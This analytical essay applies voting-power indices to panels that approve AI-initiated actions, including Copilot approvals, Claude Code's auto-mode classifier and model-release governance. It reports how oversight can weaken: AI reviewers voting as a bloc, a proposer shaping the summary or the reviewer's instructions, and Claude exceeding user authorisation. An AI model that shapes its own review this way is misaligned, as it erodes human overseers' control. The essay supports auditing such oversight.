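Napel and Widgrén (2002), in *Strategic Power Revisited*, accept much of this but reject Garrett and Tsebelis's later call for "a moratorium on the proliferation of index-based studies". There is good reason to ignore today's governments when working out which voting weights would be fair, but an estimate of how much influence a country will have over the next few years should use what is known about everyone's preferences.

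An earlier attempt to combine the two approaches measured how close the outcome comes, on average, to what each member wants. Napel and Widgrén show that this measures success, which may have nothing to do with power. In one of their examples, the eldest of four boys proposes what to do each afternoon and the other three vote on it. His little brother comes along but has no vote. The two brothers tend to like the same things, so the little brother gets what he wants more often than the boys who can vote.

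Their own measure compares the actual outcome with the outcome if one member had acted differently or wanted something slightly different. The analyst makes this comparison for each situation that might arise and averages the results. Classical indices are special cases in which members simply vote yes or no with given probabilities.

A 2-of-3 panel whose members accept payments of up to £2,000, £5,000 and £9,000 shows the difference. A requester who knows these limits and wants as much as possible asks for £5,000. The two more generous approvers say yes, and both are pivotal. Lowering the middle approver's limit to £4,000 would reduce the payment to £4,000, but lowering the most generous approver's limit to £8,000 would change nothing. On the new measure, only the middle approver has power over the amount. If the requester needs just £3,000, the votes are the same, but no small change in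 anyone's limit would affect the payment.

How much this matters depends on who makes the proposals. In *Strategic vs. Non-strategic Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers*, Napel and Widgrén modelled a procedure in which the Council can accept a Commission proposal by qualified majority but can change it only unanimously. When the Commission's preferences were independent of the member states' and drawn from the same distribution, the states' relative power was close to what the classical indices gave. When the Commission shared the views of the Council's median member, the results differed substantially from the indices. As with the £3,000 request, the Commission could often get exactly what it wanted, so the pivotal state's precise position didn't matter.

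### Evidence from shareholders

Voting records from company meetings are poor evidence for testing the indices, because many fund managers avoid voting and put pressure on directors in private. A shareholder can therefore control a company without visibly deciding anything, so Leech instead compared the indices with expert opinion about how large a holding gives control.

Leech used 444 large British companies without a majority owner and recorded every holding above 0.25 percent in 1985 or 1986. In their 1932 study of American corporations, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means put the usual threshold for working control at about 20 percent of the votes, while the London Stock Exchange's listing rules set it at 30 percent. Leech reasoned that the largest shareholder's index should almost always be close to 1 if they held more than 30 percent, often if they held between 20 and 30 percent, and virtually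 never if they held less than 15 percent.

The table shows the results for the largest shareholder. Where two figures appear, they come from different assumptions about the small holdings that Leech could not observe.

| Largest holding | Companies | Median Shapley–Shubik index | Median Banzhaf index | Companies with Shapley–Shubik of at least 0.95 | Companies with Banzhaf of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
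| Over 40% | 19 | 0.72–0.73 | 1 | 2–3 | 18 |
| 30–40% | 30 | 0.50 | 0.85–0.91 | 0 | 11–14 |
| 20–30% | 85 | 0.30 | 0.37–0.46 | 0 | 4–10 |
| 15–20% | 42 | 0.21 | 0.22–0.30 | 0 | 0–3 |
| Under 15% | 268 | 0.09 | 0.09–0.15 | 0 | 0 |

The Banzhaf index also responds more than the Shapley–Shubik index to the size of the second-largest holding. The largest shareholder held about 22 percent at both Sun Life and Liberty, but Sun Life's next largest held 3.5 percent, while Liberty's held almost as much as its largest. The largest shareholder's Banzhaf index was at least 98 percent at Sun Life and between 20 and 23 percent at Liberty. The Shapley–Shubik index differed much less, at 28 percent for Sun Life and 25 percent for Liberty.

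Leech concluded that researchers should reject the Shapley–Shubik index for this purpose and had no reason to reject the Banzhaf index. Rejecting Shapley–Shubik is well supported if one accepts his standard. His conclusion about Banzhaf is generous, because above 30 percent the index reached 0.95 in only 29 to 32 of 49 companies, which is not "almost always". Some of the exceptions make sense, such as M and G Group, where one shareholder held 43 percent and another held 32 percent.

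The Banzhaf index may also be right for the wrong reason. It gives a 22 percent holding almost complete control because it assumes that thousands of small shareholders vote independently and cancel each other out, an assumption that Gelman and colleagues found does not hold for voters. In practice many small shareholders don't vote at all, so someone with 30 percent has a majority whenever the other shareholders cast less than 30 percent of all possible votes between them. Either cancellation or low turnout would produce the control that the experts described, and the study cannot show which one is responsible.

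Other tests are few and their results are mixed. In an earlier test that Leech lists, William Riker followed deputies who changed parties in the French National Assembly in 1953 and 1954, and did not find that they moved to parties where the Shapley–Shubik index gave them more power. Steven Brams found that the Banzhaf index fitted the outcomes of disagreements between the US House and Senate better than the Shapley–Shubik index did. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in which people bargained over votes in supervised online chat rooms. Two standard indices reflected the power of a block of votes, while other indices and simple proportion did not. The chat rooms excluded party loyalty and most other political forces, so the result supports the indices under conditions close to those they assume. De Raaij and colleagues still describe the evidence on which classical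 index is better as contentious.

### Power among people with equal votes

The nine justices of the US Supreme Court have one vote each and decide by majority, so every classical index gives each justice one ninth of the power. Paul Edelman and Jim Chen ranked the justices using the coalitions that had formed in real cases instead of all possible coalitions.

People with equal votes can be pivotal at different rates. Suppose four justices on a court usually lean one way, four lean the other, and the ninth is in between. In a 5–4 decision, all five members of the majority are pivotal. The ninth justice is in every such majority, while each of the others is in about half of them if the two sides win equally often. The ninth is therefore pivotal about twice as often as anyone else.

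This kind of ranking describes particular colleagues and cases. If one justice retires, someone else may become the one in the middle, even though the rule and everyone's votes stay the same.

### Estimating pivotality from a log

An auditor can apply the same idea to an approval panel that keeps a record of votes. For each decision and each approver, the auditor works out the result twice, once with that approver voting yes and once with them voting no, and leaves the other votes as they were. If the two results differ, the others had left the outcome open and the approver was pivotal. Here are four requests under a 3-of-5 rule:

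| Request | A | B | C | D | E | Result | Pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | approved | nobody |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | approved | nobody |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | approved | A, B, D |
| 4 | no | yes | no | yes | no | refused | A, C, E |

Dividing the number of decisions in which an approver was pivotal by the total number of decisions, N, gives an estimated rate, r. If the decisions are independent of each other, the standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's random error, is:

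√(r × (1 − r) / N)

Suppose the five approvers vote independently and each says yes 90 percent of the time. Each is then pivotal with probability 0.049, by the propensity formula given earlier. A log of 200 decisions would therefore contain about ten in which a given approver is pivotal, and the estimated probability would have a standard error of 0.015. If the auditor finds ten, the estimate is 0.05, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.027 to 0.090. The log is too short to distinguish an approver who is pivotal 4 percent of the time from one who is pivotal 8 percent of the time. Halving the standard error would take 800 decisions.

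Ranking the five approvers by their counts would also be a mistake. All the counts come from the same 16 or so close decisions, so a difference between 8 and 12 could easily be chance. Over 200 decisions, each approver stops only about one by refusing.

Missing votes can badly distort the estimate. Many approval systems close a request as soon as it has enough approvals, so under a 3-of-5 rule the log shows three yes votes and two blanks. If the auditor counts the blanks as no votes, nearly every approved request looks like a 3–2 decision, and each approver appears to be pivotal about 60 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The auditor can avoid this by having all five approvers answer a random sample of requests without seeing each other's answers.

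### When votes are correlated

The figure of 0.049 assumes that approvers decide independently. The table shows how it changes under a 3-of-5 rule when each approver still says yes to 90 percent of requests but their votes are related in various ways.

| How the approvers vote | Probability that each is pivotal | Expected cases in 200 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Independently on every request | 0.049 | 10 |
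| All approve half the requests; on the rest, each independently says yes 80% of the time | 0.077 | 15 |
| All give the same answer on half the requests; on the rest, they vote independently | 0.024 | 5 |
| All give the same answer every time | 0 | 0 |

Correlation can raise or lower the rate. In the second row, approvers agree more than they would by chance, yet close votes are more common because their disagreements are concentrated in a group of harder requests. In the last two rows, approvers follow each other or a common source, and close votes are rarer.

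Counting from the log picks up these differences without a model, which is its main advantage over calculating from an average approval rate. The log can also be used to test whether approvers vote independently. In 200 decisions, five independent approvers, each with a propensity of 0.9, would produce about 118 unanimous approvals and 0.002 unanimous refusals on average. Even one unanimous refusal is therefore strong evidence that the approvers were responding to the same thing.

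The count has a deeper problem when one approver follows another. Suppose B always copies A, while C, D and E decide independently. If the auditor changes A's vote and leaves B's as it was, A appears to be pivotal 4.9 percent of the time. But if A had voted differently, B would have too. Together they are pivotal whenever C, D and E are not unanimous, which happens for 27 percent of requests. A's actual influence is therefore more than five times the counted figure, and B has no influence of its own despite having the same count as A.

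Comparing approval rates doesn't show whether A or B leads. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, expresses a voter's power as the probability of an outcome when the voter supports it, minus its probability when the voter opposes it. For independent voters, this equals the probability of being pivotal. In the example, the panel approves 99.9 percent of requests when A says yes and 72.9 percent when A says no, a difference of 27 points, which is correct for A. But B gets the same figures, because B always votes as A does. Even a null player would score 1 if they always agreed with a dictator. To find out who leads, the auditor needs other evidence, such as when each person voted, or cases in which B had to answer first.

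Correlation between requests can also increase the standard error. If the 200 decisions are 40 batches of five nearly identical requests, and each approver votes the same way on all five, the log contains only 40 independent decisions. The standard error is 0.034 instead of 0.015.

### Unanimous decisions

When all five approvers say yes, each is pivotal under a 5-of-5 rule, but none is under a 3-of-5 rule. So if a panel nearly always agrees, most counts of pivotal votes under a 3-of-5 rule will be close to zero.

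A short log can easily contain no decisions in which a given approver was pivotal. With independent votes and a propensity of 0.9, an approver has a 22 percent chance of never being pivotal in 30 decisions. A count of zero in 200 independent decisions is still compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a true rate of up to 1.5 percent, so determining whether the approver is a null player requires checking the rule itself.

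A larger sample would not settle the matter, because members can influence a proposal before anyone votes on it. In the EU Council, for example, when all 27 states support a proposal under the ordinary rule, not even Germany is pivotal, since the other 26 have about 81 percent of the population. Counting pivotal votes would therefore show almost no influence for any state, even though a government that could help block a proposal may have obtained changes to it before the vote. Consensus could also mean that some governments had given up on opposing the rest.

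The same is true of an approval panel. A requester who knows that the finance director refuses payments above £50,000 may never ask for more. The director's record then contains only yes votes, none of them pivotal, although the limit has shaped every request. Drafts, withdrawn requests and comments made before the vote are better evidence of this influence than the votes.

### Partial credit for a shared result

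A zero count is also a poor measure of responsibility. If all five approvers authorise a payment to a fraudster under a 3-of-5 rule, each can truthfully claim that the payment would have gone ahead without their vote. If that excused them, nobody would be responsible for the payment.

The political philosopher Arash Abizadeh thinks the classical measures make a mistake here. Abizadeh argues in *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* that two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment both help cause the death, even though either shot would have been enough. The votes in a 5–0 decision likewise cause the result together, even though there are more of them than necessary.

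Abizadeh and Vetta (2024), in *A recursive measure of voting power that satisfies reasonable postulates*, turn this into a measure that gives partial credit. Under a k-of-n rule, it works as follows for a single decision:

1. An approver on the losing side scores 0.
2. An approver who is pivotal scores 1.
3. For any other approver on the winning side, imagine that one member of that side, chosen at random, changes their vote. Work out the approver's score in the new situation for each possible choice, and take the average.

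The third step may lead to another situation in which nobody is pivotal. The analyst then repeats the step, which is why the measure is called recursive. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a 3–0 vote under majority rule. If one of the other two voters changes sides, the approver and the remaining voter are both pivotal, and the approver scores 1. If the approver changes sides, they score 0. Two of the three possible changes give 1, so the approver's overall score is 2/3.

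When a 3-of-5 quorum approves 5–0, one approver switching to no leaves a 4–1 vote, and any given approver is still on the winning side in four cases out of five. A second switch leaves a 3–2 vote, where three of those four supporters remain and all three are pivotal. Each approver's score is therefore 4/5 × 3/4, or 0.6. In general, when m approvers say yes and k are needed, each of the m scores k/m.

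| Vote under a 3-of-5 rule | Pivotal approvers | Score of each yes voter | Score of each no voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | none | 0.6 | – |
| 4–1 | none | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3–2 | the three who said yes | 1 | 0 |

The recursive measure of an approver's power under the rule is the average of these scores over all combinations of votes. Under a 3-of-5 rule, each approver gets 0.6, compared with a Banzhaf measure of 0.375. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) sets out five conditions that a measure should meet when some voters have a veto. The recursive measure meets all five, while the Shapley–Shubik index fails two and the Banzhaf measure fails four. This argument for the recursive measure will persuade only people who find the conditions reasonable.

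Abizadeh and Vetta's measure suits questions about who contributed to a decision, but it does not replace the count of pivotal votes. An auditor still needs that count to find out whether one person's refusal would have stopped the payment, which it would not have done in a 5–0 vote.

Applying the measure to a log can also give careless approvers higher scores than careful ones. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the scores in every decision add up to 3, so the average approver gets 0.6 on any log, whether the panel is divided or always agrees. Individual scores depend on how often each person is on the winning side. Abizadeh sees this as an advantage because it shows how members of a permanent minority can have less power than others despite equal votes. On an approval panel, though, an approver who reads every request and is often outvoted will score lower than a colleague who clicks yes on everything.

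## Modelling the rules under which people approve AI actions

Approval rules cover AI-initiated actions ranging from a single command on a programmer's computer to a police-style face match, as well as companies' releases of AI models. Most of these rules can be written as a simple game in a line or two. Treating them as voting games is a proposal for how an auditor could read them, and the values below are calculated from the wording of each rule.

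### Rules that require two people

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act forbids organisations using such a system from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, includes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. The requirement doesn't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes account of the changes made by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

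This is a 2-of-n rule, where n is the number of people the organisation has authorised to confirm matches. The law sets the 2, but the organisation chooses n. With two authorised people, each has a veto. For any n, the earlier formula for an approver's probability of being pivotal becomes:

(n − 1) × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻²

The middle two columns of the table use a propensity of 0.9. The last column assumes that each person independently confirms 20 percent of wrong matches.

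| Authorised people | Probability that each is pivotal | Preventive power of each | Wrong matches that get two confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.0036 | 0.003 | 26% |

These figures are the same whether all five people examine every match or an operator asks one after another until two agree. On a literal reading, two confirmations satisfy Article 14(5) even if three other people have refused, because a refusal has no effect under the article. An organisation can avoid this by assigning two people to each match in advance and accepting no substitutes if one refuses. In a pool of five, each person would then be assigned to two fifths of the matches and pivotal in 90 percent of those, or 36 percent of all matches. That is a hundred times as many as when any two of the five can confirm a match.

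A common security control has the same form. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces it from the catalogue of the US standards institute NIST. Two authorised people must approve certain commands before they are executed, and organisations should consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Rotation helps only if it determines who may approve a particular request. If any two members of a pool of five can approve a request, two corrupt members can approve anything. If the software picks the pair at random for each request, it will pick those two for one request in ten on average.

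### The proposer's yes

It also matters whether the person who started the request can be one of the two approvers. The AI Act's explanatory text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, allows the system's operator to be one of the two people who confirm a match. Both may work for the same organisation, and automatic log entries can be enough to record their checks. If the operator has already decided that the match is right, only the second person's decision is still open.

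An AI system that proposes an action and also has a vote is certain to vote yes, so any calculation that gives it a 50 percent chance of refusing its own proposal includes situations that never arise. Removing the proposer from the list of approvers and subtracting its votes from the quota corrects this. For example, if the proposing system is one of the five approvers under a 3-of-5 rule, the other four face a 2-of-4 rule.

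Each cell below gives the value when the proposer votes like everyone else, followed by the value when its yes is certain.

| Rule, counting the proposer | Rule the others face | Banzhaf measure of each other approver | Preventive power of each | Requests refused at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1-of-2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.33 | 2.8%, 1% |
| 3-of-5 | 2-of-4 | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.375, 0.27 | 0.9%, 0.4% |
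| 3-of-3 | 2-of-2 | 0.25, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 27%, 19% |

The Banzhaf measure does not reflect the change in the first two rows. Under the 3-of-5 rule, an approver's chance of being pivotal goes from 6 in 16 to 3 in 8, so it stays the same. But the approvers other than the proposer are less able to stop a request, and the panel refuses fewer than half as many requests. An auditor who conditions on the proposer's yes should therefore also report preventive power.

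GitHub, which hosts software projects, has an AI agent called Copilot that can write code and submit it as a pull request, a set of changes that others review before it becomes part of the project. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that if a project requires approvals, the user's approval won't count towards the required number. GitHub makes clear elsewhere that "the user" here is the person who asked Copilot for the changes.

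Suppose A, B and C work on a project that requires one approval. When A asks Copilot for a change, either B or C can approve it, and A is a null player in that vote. If the project requires two approvals, B and C each have a veto. The roles change when someone else makes the request, so the auditor should calculate each person's power separately for each requester. If all three make the same number of requests under the two-approval rule, each has a veto over two thirds of Copilot's pull requests and no vote on the rest.

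Suppose a rule requires two approvals and counts the requester's. It sounds stricter than GitHub's rule with one required approval, which doesn't count the requester's. But if the requester is certain to approve, both leave everyone else with a 1-of-(n − 1) rule, and the only difference is that the two-approval rule also records the requester's approval in the log.

### AI reviewers with a vote

Copilot can also review pull requests, including those that people write. GitHub says these reviews are comments by default and don't count as approvals. In September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a public preview in which administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the required number. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files.

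With the option on, Copilot's approval alone is enough to authorise a change to those files if the project requires only one approval. A person can still approve something that Copilot hasn't, so Copilot isn't a dictator in the strict sense. Requiring two approvals ensures that at least one comes from a person, as long as Copilot is the only AI reviewer with a vote. Administrators should check how the setting treats pull requests that Copilot itself wrote, because the proposal and the approval could then come from closely related systems.

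A panel with several AI reviewers can lose its human check without any change in the quota. Under a 3-of-5 rule with three AI reviewers and two people, if the AI reviewers always agree, they act as a single bloc and the rule becomes [3; 3, 1, 1]. The bloc is then a dictator, and both people are null players.

Three copies of one model with the same instructions may well agree most of the time. Even if the AI reviewers act as a bloc on only 80 percent of requests and vote independently on the rest, each person's probability of being pivotal at p = 0.9 falls from 0.049 to 0.01, because a person can be pivotal only when the AI reviewers vote independently.

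The obvious remedy is to require at least one human approval. When all five vote independently, this barely changes the rule, because only one of the 32 combinations of votes switches from approval to refusal, the one in which all three AI reviewers say yes and both people say no. But when the AI reviewers vote as a bloc, that combination is the only way an action can pass over both people's objections, so refusing it gives them some power. The table compares this remedy with two stronger ones, treating the AI reviewers as a bloc throughout.

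| Rule | Banzhaf measure of the AI bloc | Banzhaf measure of each person | Preventive power of each person | Probability that each person is pivotal, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3-of-5, at least one person | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 3-of-5, both people | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.81 |
| AI reviewers share one vote, 2-of-3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

Under the "at least one person" rule, the AI bloc still has a veto, and a requester needs approval from only the more lenient of the two people. Raising the quota to 4-of-5 has the same effect as long as the AI reviewers vote together. Requiring both people gives each a veto but delays approval when one is away. Giving the AI reviewers a single vote between them is the only option in the table that lets the two people approve something the AI reviewers reject, which may or may not be desirable.

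### Approving the release of a model

The bodies that decide on a new AI model often have different powers. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs before release. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee can also delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

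In a simple model of a release decision, the leadership must say yes and the committee must not object. Each then has a veto, and each scores one half on both classical indices. However, the leadership has to act for a release to happen, while the committee only has to act to stop one, so a committee that never meets counts as a yes. The advisory group is a null player, although its recommendation may shape every decision the leadership makes.

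Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, required two bodies to approve some decisions, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If a decision to go ahead rested partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what already exists, both the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, had to approve it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four later revisions, the last effective on 8 July 2026, so an auditor would need to check whether the current text keeps this rule.

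Members of the two bodies may have unequal power even though the bodies themselves have equal power. Suppose, for illustration, that the board had five members and the trust three, and that each body decided by majority. A director would be pivotal on the board with probability 0.375, and the board would be pivotal with probability 0.5, so the director's Banzhaf measure would be 0.19, compared with 0.25 for a trustee. These figures assume that everyone votes independently, so they could change if anyone sits on both bodies or if one body appoints the other's members.

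### How often people say yes

Claude Code is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the prompts that ask permission for an action. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 percent. However, users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

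These users decide alone, and most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands. Still, their approval rates show how much the propensity to approve can depend on the kind of request. If three people voted independently under a 2-of-3 rule, each would be pivotal for about 6 percent of requests at the approval rate for permission prompts, and for 48 percent at the rate for plans.

A high approval rate might mean that people are right to approve. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, stopped it.

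The panel figures below apply that rate to people who vote independently.

| Who must approve | Dangerous commands approved |
|---|---|
| One person | 86% |
| 2-of-3 | 95% |
| 3-of-5 | 98% |
| 2-of-2 | 75% |
| 3-of-3 | 65% |
| 5-of-5 | 48% |

A majority panel does worse than one person because each member is more likely to be wrong than right. Requiring unanimity helps, but a panel of five would still approve nearly half of the dangerous commands. Real panels could do better, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. They could also do worse if each approver assumes the others have checked.

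The testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. For a 2-of-2 panel, this drop would raise the share of dangerous commands approved from about 69 to 90 percent.

Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI system that allows or blocks each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89 percent), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed.

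If a command needed a yes from both the tester and the classifier, each would have a veto and a Banzhaf measure of one half. But the classifier's refusal would have decided 800 cases and the tester's only six. Adding the tester would raise the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If their decisions were independent, testers would have stopped 13.6 percent of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 16 instead of six. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people and the classifier tend to miss some of the same things.

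Anthropic published these results to support a product change. Since 14 August 2026, the classifier has replaced most permission prompts by default in new Claude Code sessions on several Anthropic plans. The experiment is good evidence that people click through prompts, but weaker evidence of how a small panel would treat a few serious requests. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems.

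### Actions that never reach the panel

An approver's probability of being pivotal applies only to the requests that reach the panel. Suppose an AI system takes 1,000 actions a month and refers 20 of them to a 2-of-3 panel whose members each say yes 90 percent of the time. Each approver is pivotal for 18 percent of the 20, or 3.6 actions a month. Since each approver refuses 10 percent of the time, a given approver's refusal changes the outcome about once in three months.

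The other 980 actions depend on the sorter that classes them by risk, which may be a person, a classifier or a list of rules. An auditor can add the sorter to the game as another player. An action then goes ahead if the sorter marks it as safe or if two of the three approvers say yes. The sorter's power to initiate is 1, because its approval turns any losing coalition into a winning one. It has no veto, since the panel can still approve any action the sorter refers to it.

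If the panel saw all 1,000 actions and had the same propensity for each, it would refuse 28. The sorter can let any of those 28 through by not referring it to the panel. The sorter can therefore settle nearly eight times as many decisions as each approver does, although it isn't on the list of approvers.

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions in three stages. Fixed rules and the user's settings allow some actions, such as reading files. Changes to files inside the project also go ahead without further checks. Everything else goes to the classifier. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. The classifier should never allow a few categories of action, such as sending secrets outside the company. For those, the user has to leave auto mode or run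 the command themselves.

In an earlier test on 10,000 actions by Anthropic's own employees, this process blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. It also allowed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded what the user authorised. The remaining approvers never vote on a dangerous action that the classifier mistakes for a safe one, so their power depends heavily on how often it makes that mistake.

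Approvers may also give up their votes by approving requests in advance. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that allowed some commands without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. Counting other settings, 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands. In auto mode, Anthropic sets aside the broadest of these rules so that the classifier still checks the commands.

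On a shared project, one administrator can remove everyone's vote by changing a setting. Copilot's pull requests can trigger workflows, which are automated jobs that may have access to passwords and other secrets. By default, these workflows don't run until a person approves them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets administrators drop this requirement to save time. Under the dual-authorisation control, each organisation likewise defines which commands need two approvals.

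Referring more actions to the panel may add few pivotal votes. Suppose the 20 referred actions are the doubtful ones, with a propensity of 0.6. Each approver on the 2-of-3 panel is pivotal in an average of 9.6 of them. Referring another 180 routine actions with a propensity of 0.99 adds only 3.6 pivotal votes per approver, so ten times as many referrals produce about 37 percent more pivotal votes. If the extra prompts also make people less careful, as they did in Anthropic's experiment, the panel could stop fewer dangerous actions.

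### Who writes the summary

Approvers often decide from a short description, and whoever writes it can influence every vote at once. Suppose each member of a 2-of-3 panel independently approves 95 percent of requests that come with a favourable summary, but only 30 percent of the same requests when the summary is unfavourable. The panel then approves 99.3 percent of requests with the favourable summary and 21.6 percent with the unfavourable one, so the writer's choice changes the probability of approval by about 78 percentage points. Each approver has only a 0.095 probability of being pivotal when the summary is favourable and 0.42 when it is not.

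The numbers are invented, but an auditor could measure the effect by giving similar approvers different summaries of the same request. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has this kind of influence, and so does Copilot when it reviews code without a vote. Each Copilot review now assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment doesn't count towards the required number of approvals, but a busy reviewer may read nothing else.

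The danger is greatest if the proposing system writes the summary, since it would both choose the action and make the case for it. To avoid this, Anthropic gives its classifier the user's request and Claude's proposed action, but not Claude's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous. Anthropic also leaves out the results of earlier actions, because web pages and files can contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. But without them, the classifier sometimes cannot determine where a detail came from. If Claude proposes deleting a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether Claude looked up the name or made it up.

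Similarly, human approvers could look at the exact command or payment before reading the system's reasons for it. They would need enough time and knowledge to understand it, and a large change to a program is harder to understand than a single command.

The instructions that a reviewer follows can matter as much as the summary. Copilot's code review takes its custom instructions from the version of the project that contains the proposed changes. Developers can therefore test new instructions before adopting them, but a pull request can also change the instructions for its own review. If Copilot's approval counts, whoever opens a pull request has some influence over one of the votes on it. A project can limit this by requiring a person's approval for any change to the instruction files.

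People can also influence a decision by choosing who writes the assessment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for outside experts to review the company's reports on the risks of its models. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request these reviews and approve the reviewers since April 2026. The trust can therefore reject a reviewer it considers too close to the company, even when it has no vote on the decision.

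## Auditing a panel of approvers step by step

A hypothetical company lets an AI system propose changes to its customer database, and a panel of five decides whether to make them. The members are the chief executive (E), the safety officer (S), the lawyer (L), the head of operations (O) and an AI reviewer (R). The charter requires three approvals, including at least one from E or S.

The auditor starts with the written rule, then corrects for votes that never vary, and then for approvers who follow each other. The auditor tests changes to the rule only after making these corrections, because a change that gives every approver some power under the written rule can still leave one with none in practice.

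### The rule on paper

Any three members can authorise an action unless they are L, O and R. Any four or five members can too, so 15 of the 32 possible coalitions win. In the table, ESL means that E, S and L say yes and the others don't. A dash marks a coalition that cannot arise under the assumption at the top of the column.

| Winning coalition | Pivotal under the written rule | Pivotal if R always approves | Pivotal if O also follows E |
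|---|---|---|---|
| ESL | E, S, L | – | – |
| ESO | E, S, O | – | – |
| ELO | E, L, O | – | – |
| SLO | S, L, O | – | – |
| ESLO | nobody | – | – |
| ESR | E, S, R | E, S | – |
| ELR | E, L, R | E, L | – |
| EOR | E, O, R | E, O | E–O bloc |
| SLR | S, L, R | S, L | S, L |
| SOR | S, O, R | S, O | – |
| ESLR | nobody | nobody | – |
| ESOR | nobody | nobody | E–O bloc |
| ELOR | E | E | E–O bloc |
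| SLOR | S | S | – |
| ESLOR | nobody | nobody | nobody |

Under the written rule, E and S are each pivotal in 7 of the 16 ways the others can vote, which gives each a Banzhaf measure of 0.44. L, O and R are each pivotal in 5, which gives each a measure of 0.31. The panel looks sound so far, since nobody can authorise or veto an action alone, although E and S can block any action together.

### An approver who never refuses

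Suppose the log covers 200 AI-initiated actions and R approved all of them. Then R probably refuses fewer than 1.5 percent of requests like these, but few of the 200 may have deserved a refusal. The auditor can learn more by giving R test requests that it ought to refuse.

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) gives reason to expect a poor result. In that study, AI judges rated feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. They accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. A reviewer of database changes could do better or worse, so R's own test results matter more.

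If R always approves, the only winning coalitions that can arise are the ten that contain R. Any two humans, except L and O together, can then authorise an action. E and S are each pivotal in 4 of the 8 ways the other humans can vote, and L and O are each pivotal in 2. The Banzhaf measures of E and S rise to 0.5, but their preventive power falls from 0.47 to 0.4, so they can block less than before. The preventive power of L and O falls from 0.33 to 0.2.

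This matters even if R doesn't approve everything. If R caught a quarter of the bad requests, those would need approval from three of the four humans, but the rest would still need only two.

### An approver who copies another

In the same log, E and O refused the same 20 requests and no others. O reports to E and nearly always voted second. S refused only 9 of the 20 and L only 8, so flaws in the requests don't easily explain why O refused every one.

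A direct test is to hide E's vote from O on some requests. E refuses only a tenth of requests, so 40 ordinary ones would include about four refusals. The auditor may need to add test requests that E is likely to refuse.

Advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made a similar change in 2007, when members switched from voting one after another to voting simultaneously. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, which covers 563 meetings, reports that the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45 to 26 percent. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimate that about half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that panelists actually did so in 9 percent of sequential votes.

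However, *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* attributes most of the drop in unanimity to broader discussion before the vote. Members who could no longer see earlier votes had more reason to ask their colleagues for their views. The auditor should therefore choose the test requests at random and hide E's vote only after discussion has ended. Otherwise, E and O might disagree more often only because they had talked more.

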